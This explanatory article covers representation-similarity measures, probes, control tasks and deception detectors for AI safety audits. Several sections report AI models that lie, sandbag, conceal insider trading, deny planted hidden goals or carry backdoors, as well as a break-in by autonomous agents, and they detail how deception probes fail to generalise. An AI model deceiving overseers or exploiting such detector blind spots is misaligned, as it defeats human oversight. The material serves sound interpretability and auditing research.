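# Probe-free measures of representation structure and what they can certify for AI safety

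## Representations, probes and the claims an audit makes

Probe-free measures of representation structure are formulas that describe how a neural network arranges its inputs internally. A network processes an input in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activations. The more familiar way to study activations is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict some property of the input or of the model's behaviour. Researchers calculate a probe-free measure directly from the activations, without training a classifier. One example is a score for how similarly two networks arrange the same thousand sentences.

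Some of these measures come from neuroscience and others from machine learning. In AI safety, their most obvious use is in audits, where outsiders test a model and check its developer's claims about it. Auditors often have limited time and access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of a break-in by autonomous OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, seven questions agreed in advance and no way to query the main model involved. Probes and probe-free measures both require a model's activations, which developers are reluctant to share for fear of exposing trade secrets and private data.

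### A representation worked out by hand

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representation as the matrix of one layer's activations on a fixed set of inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Here are the activations of an invented three-neuron layer on four sentences.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
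| A. Paris is in France | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| B. Gold is a metal | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| C. Paris is in Japan | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| D. Gold is a gas | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Column mean | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Centering subtracts each column's mean from every entry in that column. The rows become A = (2, 1, 1), B = (2, −1, −1), C = (−2, 1, −1) and D = (−2, −1, 1). The Gram matrix is the table of inner products between all pairs of rows. For A and B the inner product is 2×2 + 1×(−1) + 1×(−1) = 2, and for A and C it is 2×(−2) + 1×1 + 1×(−1) = −4. If $X$ is the centered matrix, the whole table is

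$$K = XX^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 2 & -4 & -4 \\ 2 & 6 & -4 & -4 \\ -4 & -4 & 6 & 2 \\ -4 & -4 & 2 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

After centering, the two true sentences have a positive inner product, as do the two false ones, and every true–false pair has a negative one. In the raw activations, the columns' constant offsets outweigh the differences between inputs, so the inner product is 16 for the two false sentences but 24 for the two Paris sentences.

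The Gram matrix has one row and one column per input, regardless of how many neurons the layer has, so researchers can use it to compare models of different widths. Renumbering the neurons or rotating all the activations together doesn't change it. The matrix also determines the distances between activations. For example, the squared distance between A and B is 6 + 6 − 2×2 = 8, and between A and C it is 6 + 6 + 2×4 = 20. But the calculation doesn't use the label "true", so the matrix could be the same if neuron 1 responded to how often such a sentence appears in ordinary text.

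### What a linear probe shows

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and compares the total with a threshold. For an activation vector $h$, this total is the score $w \cdot h + b$, and training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise errors on labelled examples. On the raw activations above, the weights (1, 0, 0) and the constant −3 give scores of 2, 2, −2 and −2, which separate true from false perfectly.

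This is less impressive than it looks, because a linear probe can fit all sixteen possible labellings of four points in three dimensions, unless the points lie in one plane. If someone tossed coins and happened to label A and D "yes" and B and C "no", a probe could fit those labels using neuron 3 alone. Layers of large language models have thousands of neurons, so a probe trained on only a few hundred examples can also fit arbitrary labels. Testing the probe on new inputs exposes some of this overfitting. Another check is selectivity, the margin by which a probe's accuracy on the real labels exceeds its accuracy on randomly assigned ones.

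Suppose the probe does pass. It has then shown that the information is decodable, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the activations. Whether the model's later layers use it is a separate matter, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, stress in their survey of interpretability research. One way to find out is amnesic probing, which removes the probe's direction from the activations and looks for a change in behaviour:

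$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

In the example, this sets the first centered column to zero, and no linear probe can then separate the true sentences from the false ones. A nonlinear probe still could, because the product of the two remaining columns is 1 for both true sentences and −1 for both false ones. So if the model's behaviour stays the same after the removal, the model may not have used the information, or it may have obtained it another way.

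Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran such tests on small networks they had trained to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read off the depth of nesting, but removing the direction the probe used did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about one point. The networks may still use the depth information, because further interventions suggested that it helps to set up the link between partners.

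*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports something similar in a much larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google language model. It breaks a true/false probe on this model into features, which are recurring patterns that a second network extracts from the activations. Deleting features important to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random features. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch in an image model that counts objects, where some middle-layer activations influenced the count although a probe could barely read it from them.

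None of this matters for some uses of a probe, such as an alarm, which only has to go off at the right times. A survey by Barez and colleagues describes a linear probe that detected when a model with a planted backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing would give 0.5. But the survey also lists judging a model's safety from probe results as an inappropriate use of probing.

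### Why auditors look for alternatives

A probe for deception requires examples of deception, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. A model fine-tuned (trained further) to give wrong answers to users called Alice misleads them, but probably by reflex, without trying to make them believe anything. A model that plays a swindler because the prompt asks for one may simply be following instructions. Some prompts seem to change what the model takes to be true, in which case its false statement is sincere.

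The shortage is of examples in which a model deceives for reasons of its own. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts by using a broader category that is easier to label, statements that the model has reason to regard as false, whatever its intent. In most of them the falsehood contradicts something earlier in the same conversation, so labelling it doesn't require guessing what the model believes or intends. The paper estimates that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. But because models rarely deceive spontaneously, the team had to produce its examples with games, pressure, instructions to lie and scripted answers.

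Even with plentiful labels, a trained classifier has another weakness, because it fits whatever separates its training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests probes on replies where truth and obedience conflict. For example, a user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the candidate replies are "(13)", which is correct but disobedient, and "[11]", which is wrong but obedient. On the language model Llama 3.3 70B, eight of nine probes based on earlier work scored between 0.03 and 0.39 AUROC, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. They had tracked obedience, which correlated with truth in their training data. The ninth probe passed this test but ranked answers backwards on others. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity. Across 2,000 deception probes, the choice of system prompt (the standing instruction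 at the start of a conversation) explained 70.6% of the variance in performance.

Probing itself may not be to blame. Von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the instructions demand the false answer, and the resulting probe, also linear, scored 1.000 on the bracket test. The new examples were meant to produce that result, so the probe's 0.976 on a role-play test is more informative. Most of the older probes did worse on that test, and several fell below chance. On another model, though, one of the older probes scored almost perfectly on all the tests for known confusions but only 0.171 on the role-play test, so there are presumably confusions that nobody has yet identified.

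Leaving out the classifier removes the fitting. It does not remove the choice of inputs, and a badly chosen set of sentences can mislead a Gram matrix as easily as a probe. With that proviso, three families of measures are the main candidates:

- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores the agreement between the centered Gram matrices of two representations. It needs no labels, but it does need something to compare with, usually a reference model such as an earlier or trusted version.
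- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates two tables of pairwise distances between the same inputs. The second table can come from a reference model or from the researcher's own labels, for instance a table that places all true sentences close together.
- Manifold capacity is the number of labelled point clouds per dimension that stay linearly separable under random projection. It needs labels that sort the inputs into clouds, and no reference model.

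Other measures are simple statistics of a single representation, such as how widely its points spread. They need neither labels nor a reference model, but this also makes them hard to connect to anything an auditor wants to know.

### Four claims and what it takes to certify them

An auditor might use a measurement on activations to support any of four claims:

1. These two models are related.
2. This model has changed.
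3. This distinction is present in the activations.
4. This model deceives, or has a latent goal, an objective that steers its behaviour in some situations and that it does not disclose.

The claims are ordered from those that require the least evidence to those that require the most. A later claim does not necessarily imply the earlier ones, since a model can deceive without having changed since its last release.

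Certifying a claim means supporting it with known rates of false alarms and misses over a stated range of models and inputs. Small tests don't estimate either rate precisely. If a detector raises no false alarms on twenty honest models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Certification also requires a null distribution, the scores that the measure gives when the relation in question is absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly calls for interpretability findings in general to include explicit nulls and statements of uncertainty and scope. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish.

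**Related models.** A raw similarity score means little by itself. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that several common measures give positive scores to unrelated representations, and higher ones as the number of neurons grows relative to the number of inputs. Their remedy is to shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that sentence A in one model lines up with sentence C in the other, and to recompute the score many times. If $m$ of $K$ shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, then

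$$p = \frac{1 + m}{K + 1}$$

If none of 999 shuffles scores as high as the unshuffled data, $p$ is 0.001. An auditor who tries every pair of layers and reports the best score must repeat that search after each shuffle, because two models of thirty layers each have 900 pairs that could match by chance. Even then, the test rules out only the complete absence of a correspondence. Gröger and colleagues found that separately trained image and text networks still agree, after the correction, on which inputs are near neighbours. To show that one model descends from another, an auditor would need a different null distribution, built from scores between models that developers trained independently.

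To claim that **a model has changed**, an audit needs a reference model. Almost any further training alters the activations somewhat, so the null distribution has to consist of the differences that harmless updates produce. Barez and colleagues report that some current methods for comparing two models flag features as new when fine-tuning has only rotated them. The range of inputs matters at least as much. Klabunde and colleagues point out that high similarity on one set of inputs does not establish similarity in general. For example, a model that misbehaves only after a trigger phrase may look unchanged on every input without that phrase.

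To certify that a distinction is present in a model's activations, the auditor needs labels, or inputs arranged to differ in the relevant respect. The null should include results from random labels, where there is nothing to find, and from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. A method can still find a surprising amount in such a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a probe predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews with some success from a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an early language model, presumably because the activations kept enough information about the wording for a classifier to use. A certified result would still leave open whether the model uses the distinction.

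**Deception or a latent goal.** *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts interpretability claims by Judea Pearl's three levels of evidence: what occurs together, what happens under an intervention, and what would have happened if things had been different. A score computed from recorded activations belongs to the first level. Strategic deception involves the third, because Smith and colleagues distinguish it from a reflex by what the model would have done if its audience had believed something else. Measurements of geometry therefore need to be combined with interventions and behavioural tests.

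One way around this is to treat the measure as an alarm and establish its error rates on models whose goals the auditor already knows. At present, those are mostly goals that researchers have planted. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that deny having a certain hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely, in transcripts with identical structure. Their probe distinguished the denials with an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94% of the lies at a false-alarm rate of 3%. This is strong evidence that activations can contain information that the transcript does not reveal, but it comes from a trained probe, and we don't know whether a goal that arose in ordinary training would look the same. Outside the laboratory, where lies may be much rarer, most alarms could also be false. If 100 of 100,000 denials were lies, a detector with these error rates would catch 94 of them and raise about 3,000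 false alarms.

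## Control tasks: testing whether a probe has memorised

A probe that has fitted coin-toss labels on its training sentences cannot predict the labels of new sentences, so its test accuracy will be about 50% however much it has memorised. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, avoided this problem by assigning the random labels to individual words, which recur in the test data. Their paper introduced selectivity, the check on overfitting mentioned earlier.

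### Random labels for words

The real task in their main experiment was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe sorts each word of a sentence into one of 45 classes, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The activations came from ELMo, a 2018 language model, and the sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text that linguists annotated for grammar.

The control task assigns a random class to each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary. Every occurrence of the word has that class, whatever the context. If "paint" is assigned "adverb", it counts as an adverb both in "paint the door" and in "the paint is wet". Knowledge of grammar doesn't help, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word from the activations and memorising its class. The test sentences are new, but most of their words also occur in the training sentences, so a probe that memorises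 well can score highly. The maximum accuracy is the share of test words that occur in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer probes, which were small neural networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. They also tried restricting the probes' capacity.

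| Probe | Real classes (%) | Random classes (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The hidden layers raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 21 points on the random one. Even the linear probe got 71% of the random classes right, so linearity alone doesn't prevent memorising. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, hardly helped. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units worked much better, and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

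To see what selectivity adds, suppose a probe must tell nouns from verbs, and every test word also occurs in training. Of the test words, 80% each have only one class, and the other 20% are words like "paint", whose more common class is right 60% of the time. A lookup table of each word's more common class would score 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92%. Probe A scores 95% on the real task and 58% on the control task, a selectivity of 37 points. Probe B scores 96% and 97%, a selectivity of −1. B is slightly more accurate, but it can store a label for almost every word, so memorisation could account for up to 92 of its 96 points. Its low selectivity doesn't prove that it memorised the real task, because a probe that can memorise may still have found a better method there.

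Probe A's result is also open to doubt. If the activations place nouns near other nouns, a single boundary can sort the whole vocabulary without using context. Random labels break up those groups, so A would fail the control task and look selective. Something similar happened in Hewitt and Liang's comparison, which included a network that combined ELMo's trained representations of single words with context layers whose weights were random. A linear probe on that network was 96.3% accurate with a selectivity of 20.6, although the context layers had learned nothing.

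The differences between layers are more informative. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe on it has to rely more on context. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer would seem barely better than the random one.

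### Objections and alternatives

Hewitt and Liang treat a powerful probe as a source of error. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that this is backwards. On their view, a probe estimates the mutual information between a property $Y$ and the activations $H$, which is the amount by which knowing $H$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. A weak probe underestimates this quantity, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find. And since the network computes $H$ from the input $X$ alone, the activations cannot contain more information about the property than the input does:

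$$I(Y;H) \le I(Y;X)$$

The two sides are equal if the input can be reconstructed from the activations. A layer that preserves its input therefore "encodes" every property of the text, even before training. Hewitt and Liang accept that a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from a lossless representation. I think the objection works against vague claims about what a representation contains, but it doesn't settle the practical question. An auditor's claim that a distinction is present is useful if it means that a simple classifier can recover the distinction from a modest number of examples.

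Elena Voita and Ivan Titov turned that kind of ease into a number in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, and that the sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. In one version, the labels go out in blocks. The first block of $n_1$ labels costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label, where $K$ is the number of classes. Both sides then train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to shorten the code for the next block. The total is

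$$L = n_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i \ge 2}\ \sum_{j \in \text{block } i} \log_2 p_{i-1}(y_j \mid h_j)$$

where $p_{i-1}$ is the probability that the probe trained on the earlier blocks gives to the correct label. Suppose there are 800 labels of two classes, in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. On a real task the cost might fall from 1 bit per label to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for a total of 100 + 50 + 60 + 80 = 290 bits. On a control task it might fall more slowly, to 0.95, 0.8 and 0.4, for a total of 515. The two probes could end up equally accurate, but the one that memorises needs more examples to get there. Voita and Titov tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's data, using the probe with two hidden layers at the settings that had given such low selectivity. They report that description length does not require the careful tuning that accuracy does.

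*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the use of control tasks. Its method, which tunes a prompt so that the language model produces the labels, scored 74.48% on random word classes, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This gave it the worst selectivity of the methods compared, but the paper's other tests supported the opposite conclusion. The paper argues that control tasks wrongly assume a representation can't help predict random labels. A representation that identifies each word clearly makes any labelling of words easier to learn, so a high control score partly reflects the model.

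A simpler precaution is to keep the test words out of the probe's training set. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the letters in a word, does this and argues that it makes memorising impossible. The probe indeed can't look up answers for words it never saw in training, but it can still use other shortcuts.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used both precautions. The probes were small neural networks that predicted, for example, a country's capital or a word's first letter from the activations of six language models, and the test inputs never appeared in training. A prediction counted as correct if the answer was among the probe's top ten guesses. Of the 591 probes that scored at least 95% on their training inputs, 426 (72%) had merely memorised them and scored below 10% on the new inputs. The other 165 scored at least 50%. These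 were word tasks with fewer than 100 distinct inputs each, so the 72% figure is not an estimate of how often deception probes fail. It does show that a good fit means little when the probe is large and the dataset is small.

Held-out inputs were enough to expose those 426, but the control task revealed a different problem. When the task was to name an object's usual colour, probes scored between 82% and 88% on new objects for all six models, but probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 88% and 99%. The data contain only about eight colours, so ten guesses cover most of them without any information about the object. The negative selectivity doesn't show that the models lack the information, either, because the scoring left almost no room for that information to improve the result.

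### Deleting a direction and refitting the probe

None of these methods shows whether the model uses what a probe decodes. The usual test is amnesic probing, which deletes the probe's direction from the model's activations. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) also trained a new probe on the activations after the deletion. The new probe would fail if the deletion had removed the information, but it recovered the original accuracy in every case Jiang checked. In one case, accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after.

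The reason is redundancy. Suppose a layer stores the same value twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can read the second. If the later layers use the first copy, the model's performance collapses even though the information is still there. If they use the second, performance doesn't change, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need the information. In Jiang's bracket-depth task, deletion reduced the model's accuracy by almost a third, while the refitted probe did as well as before.

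The original amnesic probing method repeats the deletion until no linear probe beats chance. Jiang also did this, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. The two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy, compared with less than 3% for the random deletions. On one task, deleting a single direction had reduced a pretrained model's accuracy by only 0.02%, but deleting the whole set removed nearly all of it. So a null result from a single deletion, such as the one Sharma and colleagues found for bracket depth, is weak evidence that a model ignores the information unless a probe refitted after the deletion also fails. Even repeated deletion removes only the information that linear probes can find.

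### From words to scenarios

In a deception dataset, the counterpart of a word type is a scenario or a prompt template. Fifty transcripts might all cast the model as a car dealer whose customer asks about past accidents. If researchers assign transcripts to training and test sets at random, the dealer scenario will appear in both. Suppose there are twenty such scenarios, and the model lies in 90% of the transcripts from ten of them and in 10% from the other ten. A probe that identifies the scenario and predicts its usual outcome will be 90% accurate without detecting anything about the particular answer.

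Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built controls for this kind of problem. They recorded a model's activations while it reasoned step by step, copied each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and noted whether the answer was correct. They then trained a probe to predict this outcome from the activation. Activations from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position.

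One control gives all the activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but leaves nothing else to predict. On Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over 25 tasks, the real probes had an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.615 and 0.552 for the controls. Position therefore explains only a small part of the result. On one task with Qwen 2.5 7B, however, the real probe scored only 0.524, slightly below the first control.

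The same controls would work for deception with "scenario" in place of "position". Labelling each scenario by coin toss would measure how easily a probe can recognise the scenario. Shuffling the honest and deceptive labels within each scenario would measure the accuracy a probe can reach from the scenario's lie rate alone, which is 90% in the example above.

Balancing the data is better still. Roleplaying, a dataset used in several of the studies below, has 371 scenarios with one honest and one deceptive answer each, so a probe that identifies only the scenario has an even chance of labelling an answer correctly. Researchers can also hold out whole scenarios or datasets from training.

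### How deception probes transfer

The best-known positive result is from Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research in 2025. They trained probes on a model that they had instructed to be honest or deceptive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes how they then tested the probes in situations where the model deceived without being told to, such as by concealing insider trading. On the Roleplaying dataset, their probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.964.

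Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reused the training design on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Three of their five probes scored 1.000 on held-out examples of the training format. The best probe on the AI Liar dataset scored 0.992, but no probe scored above 0.706 on Roleplaying.

The model's size may explain part of the gap to the earlier result. The two test sets probably gave different results because AI Liar, like the training data, pairs honest and deceptive answers that are identical word for word and varies only the system prompt. In Roleplaying, the prompt is the same and the answers differ. The probes may have detected traces of an incriminating prompt more than anything about the answer. AI Liar also has just 54 examples.

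Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, instead trained on Roleplaying and tested on three other sets with the same 8B model. AUROC was 0.874 when the model had to confirm its story about an insider trade, 0.706 when it wrote a report on the trade, and 0.606 for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test.

They then tested whether the information was missing or the probe had learned the wrong direction. They computed the principal components of the training activations, the directions along which the activations vary most, and kept the first 100. Probes trained on the target datasets within those 100 components scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the information was there. Next, they searched for the components that transferred best, still training the probe on Roleplaying. With between 8 and 15 components on average,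 the probe reached 0.929 on the insider-trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging.

That search used labelled examples of the target deception, which an auditor facing a new kind of deception wouldn't have. To select components without those examples, Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe each one and judge how well it would generalise. Using the 19 components it rated highest raised the score to 0.881 on the reports, but only to 0.662 on sandbagging. Using the components that the original probe weighted most heavily did no better than using the full set of activations.

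Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a similar pattern on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) transferred well to the others, but scored about 0.55, close to chance, on two further datasets. In one, the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the dataset labels true statements as lies because they go against what the user expects.

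A probe trained on the second of these datasets scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, as one would expect if it had learned factual truth with the labels reversed. I doubt that a true statement from a model told to play a liar is really a lie, so I find the sycophancy result more worrying.

| Study | Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (70B model) | Instructed honesty and deception | Roleplaying | 0.964 |
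| Bajwa and Poesio (8B model) | Instructed honesty and deception | AI Liar | 0.992 (best probe) |
| Bajwa and Poesio (8B model) | Instructed honesty and deception | Roleplaying | 0.706 (best probe) |
| Yoo and Skapars (8B model) | Roleplaying | Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 |
| Yoo and Skapars (8B model) | Roleplaying | Insider trading, report | 0.706 |
| Yoo and Skapars (8B model) | Roleplaying | Sandbagging | 0.606 |
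| Ying and colleagues (70B model) | One of five kinds of truth | Sycophantic lies | about 0.55 |

Training on all the datasets together restored high scores on every one of them. This shows that there is a direction common to the kinds of falsehood in the training set. It doesn't show that the same direction would catch a kind that nobody included. Ying and colleagues could also account for the transfer scores almost exactly ($R^2 = 0.98$) from a weighted similarity between two probes' weight vectors:

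$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ is the direction of the probe trained on the training dataset, $w_B$ is the direction of a probe trained on the test dataset, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe whose scores correlate with those of a nearly perfect probe will do well, so the fit is less surprising than it sounds. The measure also requires labels from the test dataset, so we can use it to explain a failure but not to predict one.

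They also found that probes for ordinary truths had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70B model before it was trained as a chat assistant, and 0.62 afterwards. An auditor therefore can't assume that a probe's error rates carry over from one version of a model to the next.

More encouragingly, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its truth probes generalise across factual domains, and do so better when the training statements cover diverse topics. This fits the study by Ying and colleagues, in which probes transferred well between ordinary truths. For deception, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that prompts aimed at particular types raised AUROC by 0.108 on average, so it recommends building separate probes for narrow types. These help an auditor who knows which type to look for.

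### What high selectivity leaves open

Barez and colleagues say that high selectivity indicates that a probe succeeds because the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". The transfer results give reason to doubt this, and a simple confound shows where the inference fails.

In an invented set of 500 deceptive and 500 honest answers, 475 of the deceptive answers are long and 475 of the honest ones are short. A probe that measures only length will be 95% accurate. If we then give each scenario a random label, length doesn't predict the labels, so the same kind of probe might score 60%, for a selectivity of 35 points. The probe has memorised very little and detects a property that the activations do encode, but that property is length rather than deception.

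A control in the style of Mehrafarin and Konstas would catch a probe that detects length instead of deception. If researchers shuffle the labels among long answers and separately among short ones, 95% of the long answers still carry the label "deceptive". The length probe also scores 95% on the shuffled labels, so its selectivity falls to zero. But a perfect detector of deception would gain only five points over this control. To tell the two probes apart reliably, researchers must first consider length as a possible confound, then collect new data in which honest answers are long as often as deceptive ones.

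Confounds like this occur in practice. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that scored 0.985 at recovering the correct answer to two-option questions when the model was concealing it. With two options, the correct answer is the one a lying model doesn't give, so a probe can read the model's output and reverse it. When the researchers trained the probe on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones, its score fell to chance. A different readout in the same paper passed this test, so the models' activations contained some information about the concealed answer. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) found a similar problem in probes for language learners' proficiency, which lost 37.9% of their performance on new collections of texts, apparently because they had partly learned the language and topic of each text.

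Random labels would probably have missed both problems, because the probe could learn the shortcuts from simple features of the data without memorising anything. Testing on other datasets is better at finding confounds that nobody has thought of, but it can't expose confounds that the datasets share. For example, the training data and AI Liar both varied the system prompt and held the answer fixed, so the score of 0.992 on AI Liar couldn't expose that confound.

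## Centered kernel alignment and the layer-matching test

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two networks' layers arrange the same inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) popularised CKA by showing that it could find matching layers in separately trained networks, which competing measures mostly could not do.

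### Computing the score

Let $X$ be the centered activations of the three-neuron layer in the earlier example, and $K$ their Gram matrix. Suppose a second network has a two-neuron layer with the centered activations A = (2, 1), B = (−2, 1), C = (2, −1) and D = (−2, −1). Its first neuron separates the Paris sentences from the gold ones, and its second, more weakly, separates true from false. If $Y$ is this matrix, its Gram matrix is

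$$L = YY^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -3 & 3 & -5 \\ -3 & 5 & -5 & 3 \\ 3 & -5 & 5 & -3 \\ -5 & 3 & -3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Linear CKA treats each table as a long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{128}{\sqrt{288}\,\sqrt{272}} \approx 0.46$$

The score is middling because both layers separate the sentences by truth and by topic, but with opposite emphasis.

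The numerator also equals $\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared inner products between each neuron in one layer and each neuron in the other. Here only two of the six inner products are non-zero, and their squares add up to 8² + 8² = 128. Because the sum includes every pair, we don't need to match neurons between the two networks.

The kernel version replaces the inner product with some other measure of how similar two inputs are. Kornblith and colleagues tried the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

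$$k(x_i, x_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a fraction of the median distance between inputs. If that fraction is 0.4, the similarity in the first network is 0.29 between the two true sentences and 0.04 between a true and a false one. A smaller $\sigma$ gives more weight to close neighbours. The remaining steps are to subtract the row and column means from both tables and apply the same formula. The linear and RBF versions gave similar results in most of the experiments, so Kornblith and colleagues used the linear one by default.

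### What leaves the score unchanged

Three kinds of change to a layer have no effect on linear CKA:

- **Translation.** Centering removes any constant added to a neuron's activations.
- **Rotation and reflection.** These leave the Gram matrix as it was, because $(XU)(XU)^\top = XX^\top$ for any orthogonal matrix $U$.
- **Uniform scaling.** Doubling every activation multiplies the numerator and the denominator by four.

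Rescaling a single neuron changes the score. If we halve the activations of the first neuron in the first network, which responds to truth, CKA with the second network rises from 0.46 to 0.70.

If we multiply a layer's activations by any invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights by that matrix's inverse, the network's output stays the same. Maithra Raghu and colleagues therefore argued in 2017 for a measure that no invertible linear map can alter, and used canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of neurons in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds the next most correlated pair of sums that is uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. One common score is the average of the squared correlations.

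In the four-sentence example this score is 1, because the first network contains perfect copies of both patterns in the second. But it would also be 1 if we filled the second layer with random numbers. The first network's three neurons can reproduce any centered pattern over four inputs, just as a linear probe could fit any labelling of them. Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that any score unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same result for every full-rank representation with at least as many neurons as inputs. Some layers of image networks have more neurons than there are images in the training set, so no available dataset would be large enough to avoid this problem.

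Their other objection applies even with unlimited data. Training by gradient descent is sensitive to the scale of different directions, and networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components. CCA discards this information. If $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the principal components of the two representations over the inputs, scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ measure the variance along them, then

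$$\text{CCA} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2 \qquad\qquad \text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

where $p$ is the number of neurons in the smaller layer. Two networks that match only in their largest components can have the same CCA score as two that match only in their smallest. With CKA, the large components dominate.

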